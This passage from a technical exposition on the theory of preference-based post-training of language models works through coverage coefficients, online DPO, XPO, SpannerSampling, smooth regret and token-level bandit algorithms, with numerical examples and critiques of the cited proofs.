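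The feedback in this framework is a noisy score, such as a proof checker might give, rather than a comparison. Foster and colleagues explain that their algorithm also works with Bradley-Terry comparisons if the loss is changed, but it then needs more labels, by a factor exponential in the reward range.

The weak oracle is a mild assumption, since language models already generate text. The strong oracle is more demanding because tilting the probabilities of complete responses can produce a distribution that no next-token model with the same kind of linear layer can represent. The paper's impossibility results hold even for learners with the strong oracle, while its main algorithm needs only the weak one. Much of the earlier work on bandits with many arms instead assumed a subroutine that returns the response with the highest $\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, which for text would mean assuming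 that the whole search problem is already solved.

### The coverage coefficient

How many draws the learner needs depends on how far the target policy $\pi^*$ is from the base model. The coverage coefficient measures this by the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Roughly, it is the number of responses the learner must draw from the base model before one with a high reward appears by chance.

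Coverage has an upper limit. The target's probability for a response is the base model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the exponential is at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. $Z(x)$ is an average of such exponentials, each at least 1, so it is at least 1 as well. Therefore

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} \le \exp(R_{\max}/\beta).$$

Suppose one response has reward 1, all the others have reward 0, and the base model gives the good one once in a million draws.

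| $\beta$ | Cap, $\exp(1/\beta)$ | Coverage coefficient | Share of the target's responses that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 21,600 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 1 million | nearly 100% |

With a strong KL penalty, the coverage coefficient is small only because the target stays so close to the base model that it also rarely gives the good response. A low coefficient therefore means that the target is easy to reach, not that it is good. With a weak penalty, the target nearly always gives the good response, and the coefficient is close to a million, the number of draws from the base model needed to find that response.

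### How length comes back

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and so is the ratio between two models' probabilities for it. Suppose that along some response, the target favors each token by a factor of 1.1. Where the base model gives a token a probability of 0.50, for example, the target gives it 0.55. Nobody would notice such a difference in a single token. Over 200 tokens it becomes

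$$1.1^{200} \approx 190{,}000{,}000.$$

The same factor of 1.1 per token gives a ratio of 6.7 over 20 tokens, about 14,000 over 100, and $3.6\times10^{16}$ over 400. Coverage is the maximum ratio over all responses, so it is at least this large if the target favors every token of just one response by this factor. The target can't do this for every response, because probabilities add up to one. Measured token by token, the ratio would be 1.1 at any length, but a learner needs further assumptions to benefit from that.

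The cap limits this growth. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can be more than about 22,000 times as likely under the target as under the base model, however long it is. The average factor per token is therefore at most about 1.05 over 200 tokens and about 1.01 over 1,000. An average factor of 1.1 per token over 200 tokens requires $\beta$ below about 0.052.

This argument holds only if the reward range stays fixed as responses get longer, as it does when each whole answer gets a single grade. If every token could instead add as much as 0.01 to the reward, a 200-token response would have a range of 2, and the cap at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 490 million instead of 22,000. The cap would also grow exponentially with length. Even with a fixed range, the cap is too large to help much when $\beta$ is as small as 0.02.

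### Online DPO: waiting for a lucky draw

Online DPO is the simplest of three algorithms that Foster and colleagues compare. In each round, it minimises the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far, then has an annotator compare two new responses from the resulting policy. It requests feedback on every response it draws, so $T_{\mathrm{comp}} = T_{\mathrm{data}}$. It explores passively, because it shows annotators whatever the current model produces.

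In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the base model gives the same ordinary answer every other time. Almost every duel then compares that answer with itself. The two terms inside the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and the label carries no information. On average, the good response first appears after about 500,000 duels.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, it constructs a base model with which online DPO can fail for $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$, 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$. With a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy online DPO produces in those rounds falls short of the best one by at least 1/8. A learner that deliberately tried both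 responses would see the better one by the second try.

For linear softmax policies in general, online DPO needs feedback of at least the order of

$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$$

in the worst case, even with few features and a modest target for accuracy. Foster and colleagues add that standard arguments also bound its feedback from above by a polynomial in the coverage and the other quantities. For online DPO, good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient, up to polynomial factors.

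### XPO: a loss that favors the unseen

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, changes two things. First, it draws one response in each duel from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the base model. Second, it adds a term to the DPO loss. After $t$ rounds, it picks the policy that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

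The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss for the winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ of each duel. The first sum is smallest when the policy gives low probability to the responses that the base model has already supplied. That probability must go to other responses, so the policy produces ones the learner hasn't seen. $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

In the two-response example, no comparison has yet involved the rare response, so the DPO part of the objective has the same value for every policy, and the added term determines which one is chosen. That is the policy that makes the ordinary response as unlikely as the class of policies allows. The rare response then comes up in the next duel. If it wins, the DPO part also favors making it more likely. If it keeps losing, the comparisons eventually outweigh the added term.

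This is a form of optimism, like an exploration bonus, though the formula contains no estimated reward. The rearrangement behind DPO writes a response's reward as the sum of two terms. The first grows with the policy's probability for the response, and the second, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the highest penalised reward attainable for the prompt. If the reward of an ordinary response is fixed, a policy that makes it less likely implies a larger $Z(x)$, meaning that better responses exist. Among policies that fit the data about equally well, XPO picks one that implies a high attainable reward.

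With linear softmax policies and numerical scores, XPO needs feedback of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a polynomial in the reward range, with no coverage term. With comparisons, the bound in Xie and colleagues also contains $\exp(4R_{\max})$, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 490 million for a range of 5. Li and Yan's example with rewards of 0, 10 and 8 shows that this dependence can actually occur. The choice of opponent also matters, because XPO can fail to explore if both responses come from the current policy, even when the base model's coverage is good.

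The loss is hard to minimise. For a linear softmax policy, the normalising sum $Z_\theta(x)$ in the DPO part cancels between winner and loser, leaving a convex function of $\theta$, so any local minimum is also a global one. The added term contains a single log-probability, so its $Z_\theta(x)$ doesn't cancel, and it makes the whole loss non-convex. Gradient descent can still run on this loss, and in practice XPO is a one-line change to online DPO. But gradient descent may stop at a poor policy, and the theorem assumes the best one. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is where exploration matters most.

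### SpannerSampling: draw many responses, ask about few

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which uses extra draws in place of extra feedback. It runs in two phases.

**Collecting informative pairs.** The learner takes a prompt, draws a pair of responses from the base model and computes the pair's width, the uncertainty measure used in the exploration bonus for linear rewards. If the width is below a threshold $\nu$, it discards the pair without requesting rewards and draws another. If the width is above $\nu$, it requests rewards for both responses, adds their feature difference to its matrix and goes on to the next prompt. It also moves on if $T_{\mathrm{span}}$ draws yield no informative pair.

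In the kettle example, after 100 duels in each direction, the pair A and B had a width of 0.1, and the pair A and D had a width of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.08, the learner would request a comparison of A and B but not of A and D.

As in the regret proof for linear rewards, the learner can't keep finding wide pairs. With 512 features, if feature differences have length at most 1 and the matrix starts with ones on its diagonal, the learner can find at most about 750,000 pairs wider than 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on how many pairs it draws, so drawing more makes the search more thorough without raising the maximum amount of feedback. The collected pairs form the "spanner", a small set of examples whose differences span the relevant directions.

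Coverage determines how many draws are enough. If the learner draws 2.2 million pairs for a prompt and finds no wide one, wide pairs probably make up at most about one in 2.2 million of the pairs the base model produces. The target is at most $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ times as likely as the base model to produce any given response. With a coverage of 22,000, the target therefore produces poorly tested responses at most about 1% of the time.

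**Refining the policy.** In each round of the second phase, the learner fits $\theta$ to all its data and draws one response from the base model as a baseline. It then draws a second response from the tilted policy $\pi_\theta$ by rejection sampling. It samples responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with the response's estimated reward.

Suppose the base model gives three responses with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The learner keeps the first response 13.5% of the time it comes up, the second 37% of the time and the third always. The three responses then make up 74%, 20% and 6% of those it keeps, which are their probabilities under the tilted policy. The average number of responses that rejection sampling draws for each one it keeps equals the coverage of the policy it samples from, meaning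 the largest ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the base model. In this example, both are 6.06.

A poor estimate of $\theta$ could make that computation enormous, because it might assign huge rewards to responses in untested directions. SpannerSampling therefore sets the estimated reward difference to zero for any pair wider than $\nu$. This rule removes uncertain responses' estimated lead over the baseline, whereas UCB1 and related algorithms add to their estimated reward. SpannerSampling can do this because its first phase has already collected labels wherever uncertainty was common. The learner requests rewards for the baseline and the tilted response, adds them to the data and repeats.

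The table sets out the costs, leaving out logarithms and, for XPO, the polynomial in the reward range.

| Algorithm | Rewards requested, $T_{\mathrm{data}}$ | Responses drawn, $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least $\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}}, \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$ in the worst case | Same as the rewards requested |
| XPO | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Two per round for feedback, but no known polynomial-time way to minimise the loss |
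| SpannerSampling | $\dfrac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta}\cdot\dfrac{d^2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\cdot\dfrac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\cdot T_{\mathrm{data}}^2$ |

With 512 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and both $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, XPO and SpannerSampling each need about 26 million rewards, the same as the optimistic algorithm for linear rewards. The lower bound for online DPO can't exceed the cap of 22,000, so for this $\beta$ the theory gives no reason to expect active exploration to save feedback. At $\beta = 0.02$, the cap is $5\times10^{21}$ and the bound for SpannerSampling is about 660 million. SpannerSampling also needs fewer rewards than XPO for stricter targets. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs about 260 million, while XPO needs 2.6 billion.

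The number of draws is polynomial but far too large to be practical. For $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and a coverage of 22,000, the formula gives about $1.5\times10^{21}$ responses. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better polynomial is possible. The trained policy is itself a rejection sampler, so even after training, the number of draws per answer is proportional to the coverage. Here that means about 22,000 draws ignoring constants, and tens of millions with the constants in the paper's proof.

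### Why every algorithm needs the draws

SpannerSampling's computation still depends on coverage, although the amount of feedback it needs does not. A lower bound in the same paper shows that no algorithm in the framework can avoid this computational dependence in general. The argument resembles the one about response 407 in the toy model, with a base model added.

There is one prompt and a very large set of $Y$ possible responses. One of them, $y^*$, has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. The feature vector of $y^*$ is a hidden unit vector $\theta^*$ with a random direction, and every other response's feature vector is zero. The reward is therefore exactly linear in the features. The base model nearly always gives the same zero-reward response and gives $y^*$ with a small probability $p$.

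The learner has three ways to find $y^*$. It can request rewards for random responses, but each guess succeeds with probability only about $1/Y$. It can draw from the base model, which takes about $1/p$ draws. Or it can guess a vector $\theta$ and use the strong oracle to draw from $\pi_\theta$. This multiplies the odds of $y^*$ by $\exp(\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle/\beta)$, which helps a great deal if $\theta$ points in roughly the same direction as $\theta^*$. But in many dimensions, a random guess is almost perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The chance that $\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle$ exceeds $\beta$ is at most $e^{-\beta^2 d/2}$, and when it doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of less than 3.

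Until one of these attempts succeeds, the learner sees only the ordinary response and rewards of zero. It would see exactly the same for any other choice of $y^*$ and $\theta^*$, so its failures don't help it choose the next guess. The theorem concludes that the learner must either request at least $Y/8$ rewards or draw a number of responses of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\},$$

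where $C$ is the limit on the coverage coefficient.

XPO is no exception, even though it draws only two responses per round. Its added term depends on $Z_\theta(x)$, which includes the features of responses the learner has not drawn. To learn that $Z_\theta(x)$ is large for some $\theta$, the learner must first encounter $y^*$, which in this framework requires drawing responses.

For realistic numbers of features, the bound for strong-oracle learners is weaker than it looks. The first term grows with $\beta$ and the second shrinks, so for a given $d$ their minimum is largest when $\beta = d^{-1/3}$. With 4,096 features, this $\beta$ is 1/16 and the bound is about $e^8$, or 3,000 draws. A bound of 190 million draws would require about 55,000 features. But a learner with only the weak oracle can't guess directions, so the first term doesn't apply. The number of draws it needs must then match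 the coverage, or the square root of the cap if that is smaller, whatever the number of features.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

XPO needs very little feedback, but Foster and colleagues prove that for linear softmax policies, no loss can keep this advantage and also be easy to minimise, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

An algorithm is *proper* if every response for which it requests feedback is drawn directly from some linear softmax policy. This includes any method that explores by minimising any loss over these policies and sampling from the result. Online DPO and XPO are proper, but SpannerSampling isn't, because it discards most of its draws before requesting feedback. By the theorem, no proper algorithm can combine feedback polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and the accuracy with computation polynomial in $d$ and $\exp(1/\beta)$, whereas SpannerSampling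 achieves both.

The conjecture is the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case, even for algorithms that use chance. The proof encodes one of these problems in the features. The problem has many clauses, each requiring particular true-or-false values for $k$ variables, and the task is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes a response, and each choice of values becomes a vector $\theta$. There is also a null response, whose features are all zero. A policy $\pi_\theta$ almost always produces the null response unless $\theta$ represents values that satisfy a large share of the clauses.

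A proper algorithm can therefore get useful feedback only by solving the logic problem or by collecting a vast number of labels on null responses. SpannerSampling avoids both by drawing from the base model until a non-null response appears. A pair of null responses has zero width, so the learner discards it without requesting a label.

This is a worst-case result, and there is no evidence that hard logic problems are hidden in people's preferences. It also concerns linear softmax policies, not full networks. But it shows a specific weakness in changing only the loss. If one draw in 10,000 is informative, a method that labels every draw needs about 10,000 labels to find an informative response, while a method that filters first needs about 10,000 draws but only one label.

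### Why ordinary preference training works

Methods such as online DPO and RLOO neither filter in this way nor search the $V^L$ possible responses. They work because coverage is a ratio in which the number of responses cancels out.

Suppose the base model answers a question well 5% of the time, and the good answers are spread over $10^{30}$ different wordings. Each wording is extremely unlikely, but a target that gives only good answers, in the same proportions as the base model, makes each one only 20 times more likely. So the coverage is 20, and it would still be 20 with $10^{60}$ wordings. When the current model generates both answers in a duel, 9.5% of the first duels pair a good answer with a bad one, so useful comparisons are available from the start.

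Ji and colleagues' result on tied best arms follows the same logic. If $A$ of $K$ arms are best and the base distribution is uniform, a target that plays only the best arms has a coverage of $K/A$. When $A$ is a small share of $K$, this is also the effective number of arms in their result.

Coverage only means that annotators see good answers. The learner still relies on shared features or network weights to apply what it learns from the labels to other wordings.

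Ordinary preference training therefore improves what the base model already produces often enough. It can turn an answer that appears 5% of the time into the usual answer, but it is poorly suited to finding a proof that the base model would write once in a million attempts. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing models had good coverage for tasks of interest. This supports the account for those tasks, but whether it holds for harder ones remains an open question.

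*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a similar division for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The number of training steps stays polynomial in the response length if the base model's probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with that length. It may be exponential if the base model does hardly better than choosing tokens uniformly at random.

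Good coverage at the start may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem in which the coverage coefficient is at most 6, but coverage worsens during policy-gradient training even while the average reward rises. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ and staying there then takes a number of gradient steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, with or without a KL penalty. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by four roughly squares that number. This result is consistent with the upper bound for online DPO, which assumes that the learner minimises its loss exactly in every round. Together, the two results suggest that a developer can lose the benefit of a good base model because of how training moves away from it.

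### Competing only with nearby policies

Another approach accepts that some responses are too rare to find and stops counting them against the learner. Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, compare the learner only with policies that stay close to a base distribution. With a language model as that distribution, a competitor $Q$ is allowed if

$$\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le \frac1h \quad\text{for every } y.$$

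Smooth regret is the learner's total shortfall from the best allowed competitor for each prompt. A competitor is allowed if its coverage is at most $1/h$. Foster and colleagues take the competitor as given and ask how large its coverage is, whereas here the analyst first chooses the coverage limit, which then determines the competitor.

With $h = 0.01$, the best competitor gives only the top 1% of the base model's output, each response 100 times as often as the base model does. If the rewards in that top 1% are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the competitor's average reward is 0.9. This is a harder standard than the rule that ignores the best 1% of arms, which would compare the learner with 0.8. A response that the base model gives once in a million times hardly matters, because no allowed competitor can give it more than once in 10,000 times. Zhu and Mineiro call this the "no needle in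 the haystack" principle.

Their algorithm, SmoothIGW, keeps a model that predicts the reward of any response. In each round it finds the response with the highest prediction, the greedy response, and draws one other response from the base distribution. It plays the drawn response with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+h\gamma\,g},$$

where $g$ is its predicted shortfall from the greedy response and $\gamma$ controls the amount of exploration. Otherwise it plays the greedy response. If $h\gamma = 10$, it plays a response with a predicted shortfall of 0.1 half the time, and one with a shortfall of 0.5 a sixth of the time. It then updates the model with the score it receives.

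The smooth regret is at most $\sqrt{4\,T\,E/h}$, where $E$ measures how well the prediction method learns. For a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, $E$ is on the order of the logarithm of the list's length. With a million candidates and $h = 0.01$, average smooth regret falls below 0.1 after roughly 550,000 rounds, however many responses there are. A learner can't do much better in general, because when the base distribution is uniform over $K$ arms and $h = 1/K$, smooth regret is the same as ordinary regret, and the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound applies with $1/h$ in place of $K$.

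The basic algorithm must be given $h$ in advance. A second version runs several copies with different values of $h$ and adapts to whichever suits the problem, but its regret is somewhat higher. *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu's 2023 dissertation, presents smooth regret as the option for actions without useful structure, alongside separate algorithms for actions with linear structure.

For text, SmoothIGW still requires a search. Zhu and Mineiro assume a subroutine that returns the greedy response, the one with the highest predicted reward, but finding that response is the problem that sampling was meant to avoid. A developer could approximate it by drawing 459 responses from the base model and taking the one with the highest predicted reward. This has a 99% chance of finding a response in the top 1% of the base model's responses by predicted reward, but their theorem doesn't cover the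 approximation.

Long responses also require a lot of feedback under this approach. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the base model does counts as a competitor only if $1/h$ is at least 190 million. With a million candidate reward functions, the guarantee then requires about a trillion rounds of feedback. For the same coverage, SpannerSampling would instead require many draws from the base model, which need no annotator.

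## Choosing one token at a time

A language model builds a response one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token response takes 20 choices among 50,000 tokens, which is a million options instead of the $10^{94}$ possible complete responses. If the learner could tell which token was best at each step, it would not have to search over complete responses or rely on the base model happening to sample a good one.

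### The tree of partial responses

The token-level view treats alignment as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. These transitions are deterministic and known in advance.

The states form a tree with the prompt at its root. In the toy model, each state branches into 10 more until the response has three digits, so the tree has 1,000 leaves, one for each response. The path to response 407 runs through 4 and 40.

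Drawing this tree doesn't make the problem easier, because the tree still has $V^L$ leaves and the annotator still judges only the leaf. Any rule for choosing tokens is a rule for choosing a leaf. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* notes that known, deterministic transitions make the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, so the $\sqrt{V^L T}$ lower bound for unstructured rewards still applies.

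The tree becomes useful if feedback arrives before the response is complete, or if the quality of a beginning is related to the quality of the endings that can follow it.

### A reward for every token

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) calculate in *DPO Meets PPO* how much it could help to give feedback earlier. In their example, a strong language model $\pi^*$ replaces the annotator, and the chance that a response is preferred is proportional to its probability under $\pi^*$. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward of a response is then $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so this reward is a sum with one term per token, $\log\pi^*(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})$.

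One learner sees only the total for each response it tries, and another sees every token's part. Neither has to deal with noise. The comparison depends on a number $\xi$, defined by the assumption that some response satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ge V^{-\xi}.$$

The more probability the judge gives one response, the smaller $\xi$ can be. In the toy model, $\xi=1$ means the judge gives its most likely response a probability of at least 1/10. The value of $\xi$ never needs to exceed $L$, because at least one response must have at least the average probability.

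According to the paper's Proposition 3.2, finding the best response takes $V^L$ tries if only the total reward is observed and $V^{\min(\xi+1,\,L)}$ tries if the reward for each token is observed. For the toy model with $\xi=1$, token rewards reduce the number of tries from 1,000 to 100.

A smaller tree shows where the saving comes from. Its vocabulary is 0 and 1, its responses have three tokens, and $\xi=1$, so the best response has a probability of at least 0.5. The judge's favourite is 010.

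| Partial response | Judge's probability | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Discard all 4 responses that start with 1 |
| 00 | 0.125 | Discard both responses that start with 00 |
| 011 | 0.125 | Discard this response |
| 010 | 0.5 | This is the best response |

Suppose the learner tries 110. The reward for the first token shows that the judge gives "1" a probability of only 0.25. Further tokens can only lower that, so no response starting with 1 can reach 0.5, and this one try eliminates all four of them. The learner needs at most four tries, whereas it might need all eight if it saw only totals.

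The elimination step works because a log-probability is never positive, so later tokens can't make up for a bad start. If a later token could earn a large positive reward, the learner couldn't discard a response based on its first token alone.

The count $V^{\xi+1}$ also depends indirectly on response length. It equals $V$ divided by $V^{-\xi}$, the guaranteed probability of the best response. If the judge gives each token of its favourite response a probability of 0.8, a 20-token response has a probability of about 0.012, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the count is about 4 million. At 100 tokens, the count is $2.5\times10^{14}$. Zhong and colleagues are right that $\xi$ is usually much smaller than the length $L$ (it is about 2 in the 100-token example), but the count still grows exponentially with length, with a base of 1.25 instead of 50,000.

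The proof also undercounts the branches the learner must check, by a factor of up to $L$. It limits them to $V^{\xi+1}$ in total, but that limit holds only for each depth of the tree separately. With a vocabulary of two tokens, $\xi=1$ and responses of 10 tokens, a small unlikely branch can split off the favourite path at every step, which leaves 11 branches to check instead of 4.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that useful token-level feedback on conversations is hard to collect. A strong model's log-probabilities would work as token rewards, but a developer with access to them could have that model write the answers instead.

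Their practical method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), takes the token rewards from DPO. Let $W(s)$ be the value of a partial response $s$, meaning the highest penalised reward that a policy can still obtain on average from that point. At the root, this is the familiar $\beta\log Z(x)$. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for adding token $a$, and $sa$ is the text after adding it, the best policy satisfies

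$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + W(sa) - W(s).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the penalised objective, no longer the judge. When the only reward comes at the end, the left side scores every earlier token by the change in value it causes. A token that raises the value from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3. RTO trains a model with DPO, uses it in place of $\pi^*$, and passes the resulting scores to PPO, along with a KL penalty and a reward-model score for the complete response.

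In the paper's experiments with Llama-3-8B, RTO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers. PPO's win rate was 19.5%, and the best of the other methods reached 25.5%. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data.

These scores help PPO assign credit, but they don't meet the conditions of Proposition 3.2. They come from a DPO model trained on comparisons of complete responses, so they can't contain information that those comparisons lacked. If no response starting with 4 has been compared, and rewards have no structure, the comparisons provide no basis for scoring 4 above 5.

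### Linear rewards don't guide the next token

Without token rewards, the learner needs some structure in the reward itself. Shin and colleagues begin with linearity. In their *tokenized linear bandit*, the learner still sees only one noisy score per complete response, but the prompt can change every round and the average score, called the utility, is linear:

$$u(x,y)=\langle\theta,e(x,y)\rangle.$$

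The embedding $e$ plays the role of $\phi$, and the learner can compute it for partial responses too.

Their Proposition 3.3 shows that this is not enough. The worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order

$$T\big(1-1/2^{L-2}\big).$$

For 20 tokens, that is 99.9996% of $T$. This seems to contradict the $d\sqrt T$ bound for linear rewards, under which average regret shrinks to zero.

The proof uses a vocabulary of two tokens and sets $\theta$ to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ in every round. For each new prompt, one randomly placed complete sequence also has the embedding $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The sequence that differs from it only in the last token has almost the same embedding. Every sequence outside this pair, partial or complete, has an embedding of zero, so the learner has no information about which token to choose until the last one. It finds the pair no more often than once in $2^{L-2}$ rounds,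 even if it knows $\theta$ from the start.

Saha and Gopalan's $d\sqrt T$ bound is for a learner that examines the features of every response before choosing. In this example, with 20 tokens, such a learner would compute about a million embeddings per round and find the good sequence every time. The proof of Proposition 3.3 limits the learner to guessing, which is appropriate only if the learner doesn't inspect complete sequences before it commits. This learner incurs regret because it fails to find the good sequence, not because it lacks feedback. The two results are consistent, but a learner can't use linearity alone to decide which token to choose next.

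### When the same ending brings two responses closer

To supply directions, Shin and colleagues add a condition they call *diminishing distance with more commons* (DDMC). For any two partial responses $y$ and $z$ of the same length, and any token $\tau$,

$$|u(x,y\tau)-u(x,z\tau)|\le|u(x,y)-u(x,z)|.$$

The condition is that appending the same token to two sequences never widens the gap between their utilities. It holds exactly if every token adds a fixed amount to the utility regardless of the surrounding tokens, because the new token then adds the same amount to both utilities.

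The condition is meant to make it safe for the learner to choose *greedily*, taking whichever token looks best now. Suppose 407 is the best response, but the learner starts with 5 because 4 and 5 have equal utility. They remain equal when 0 is appended to both, so 50 is as good as 40. If the learner then picks 53 because it looks better than 50, it is still no worse off than if it had followed the best path to 40.

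Ordinary text easily violates the condition. A reader would rate the fragments "Take two" and "take ten" about the same, since both are useless. Appending "pills" to each can turn one into correct advice and the other into an overdose, so the difference in their ratings grows from almost zero to nearly the maximum. The same happens whenever a later word determines what an earlier one meant, as with a variable in a program or a digit in a calculation.

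A weaker version of the condition compares the responses only after appending the same $k$ tokens, and the algorithm then chooses $k$ tokens at once. The example still violates this version, because "pills daily" separates the two fragments just as well as "pills". Choosing $k$ tokens at once also requires $V^k$ evaluations per step, which is 2.5 billion for two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

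### EOFUL: an optimistic choice at every token

EOFUL ("excessive optimism under the face of uncertainty") combines greedy choice with the confidence ellipsoid from linear bandits.

1. It fits $\hat\theta$ to the scores of all past complete responses and computes the ellipsoid of plausible vectors around it.
2. Starting from the prompt, it computes the embedding of the text so far followed by each possible token.
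3. It gives each token the highest utility that any vector in the ellipsoid allows, and it appends the token with the highest result.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it picks the end token or reaches the maximum length, then shows the response and records the score.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes about a million embeddings for a 20-token response. The learner can also use EOFUL to steer a frozen language model. If users' utility depends partly on a known function of the probability the model assigns to the response, the learner adds that function as a feature and runs the same algorithm.

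The theorem in the paper gives a regret of order $cL\sqrt{dT\log T}$, but its last step treats the size of the ellipsoid as a constant. By the paper's own formula, the squared radius grows in proportion to $d$. Including this gives

$$c\,L\,d\sqrt T$$

up to logarithms, which is the usual linear-bandit bound multiplied by $cL$. With 512 features, 20 tokens and $c=1.25$, average regret falls below 0.1 after about 16 billion rounds, compared with 26 million for an algorithm that can search all responses.

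The constant $c$ comes from a further assumption. Users score only complete responses, but EOFUL has to evaluate partial ones. If partial and complete responses have embeddings in different directions, the learner cannot use these scores to estimate the parts of $\theta$ it needs to evaluate partial responses. Shin and colleagues therefore assume that a partial response's embedding is at most $c$ times as long as that of the complete response, with length measured by the matrix $\Sigma_t$, their counterpart of $G_t$.

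They measured this ratio in a simulation and found that it never exceeded 1.25. This doesn't confirm what the proof requires, because both the written assumption and the measurement use $\Sigma_t$, while the proof needs its inverse, and the two can give very different ratios. Suppose $\Sigma_t$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, a complete response has the embedding $(1,0)$, and a partial one has $(0,1)$. The ratio is 0.1 when measured with $\Sigma_t$ but 10 when measured with the inverse, because the partial response points in the direction that the learner has hardly tested.

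### GreedyETC: learning one path

Their other algorithm, GreedyETC (ETC stands for "explore then commit"), drops the linear assumption but requires the same prompt in every round. It learns a single good path through the tree.

In the toy model, the algorithm submits each of the ten one-digit responses $N$ times and averages the scores. If 4 has the highest average, it fixes 4 as the first token and then tries the responses 40 to 49, again submitting each $N$ times. It chooses the second and third digits the same way, then submits the finished response in all remaining rounds.

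With $N$ of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, the regret is at most of order

$$V L\,T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}.$$

The bound now grows in proportion to the vocabulary size and the length, instead of exponentially with the length. Ignoring the logarithm, average regret for the 20-token responses falls below 0.1 after $10^{21}$ rounds, instead of $10^{96}$. The toy model takes 27 million rounds, many more than the $10^5$ that suffice when each response is a separate arm. The new round counts are high partly because $N$ is poorly tuned and doesn't account for the vocabulary size. If we divide the regret into exploration and commitment, as the paper does, setting $N$ to about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ would reduce the $10^{21}$ rounds to about $4\times10^{11}$.

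GreedyETC submits partial responses as finished answers, so DDMC has to hold here for partial responses that end immediately. Thousands of people would have to rate the answer "Take", and their ratings would have to identify the right second word.

### The first wrong token

Both proofs need another assumption because DDMC limits the size of a gap but not its direction. If 5 looks better than 4 by 0.3, a greedy learner starts with 5, but the condition still allows later tokens to reverse the order and leave 5 behind by 0.3. Shin and colleagues therefore assume that the first token to depart from the best response changes the utility by at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt T$. They argue that a single token rarely matters much, but it matters a great deal when the best response begins with "Yes" and the learner chooses "No".

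Together with DDMC, this assumption leaves almost nothing to learn. Take 407 as the best response and 583 as an arbitrary other one:

- 4 and 5 differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so 48 and 58 do too, since both end in the same token.
- 40 and 48 differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because 8 is the first departure from the best response. So 40 and 58 differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.
- Appending 3 to both keeps 403 and 583 within $2\varepsilon$, and 407 is within $\varepsilon$ of 403.

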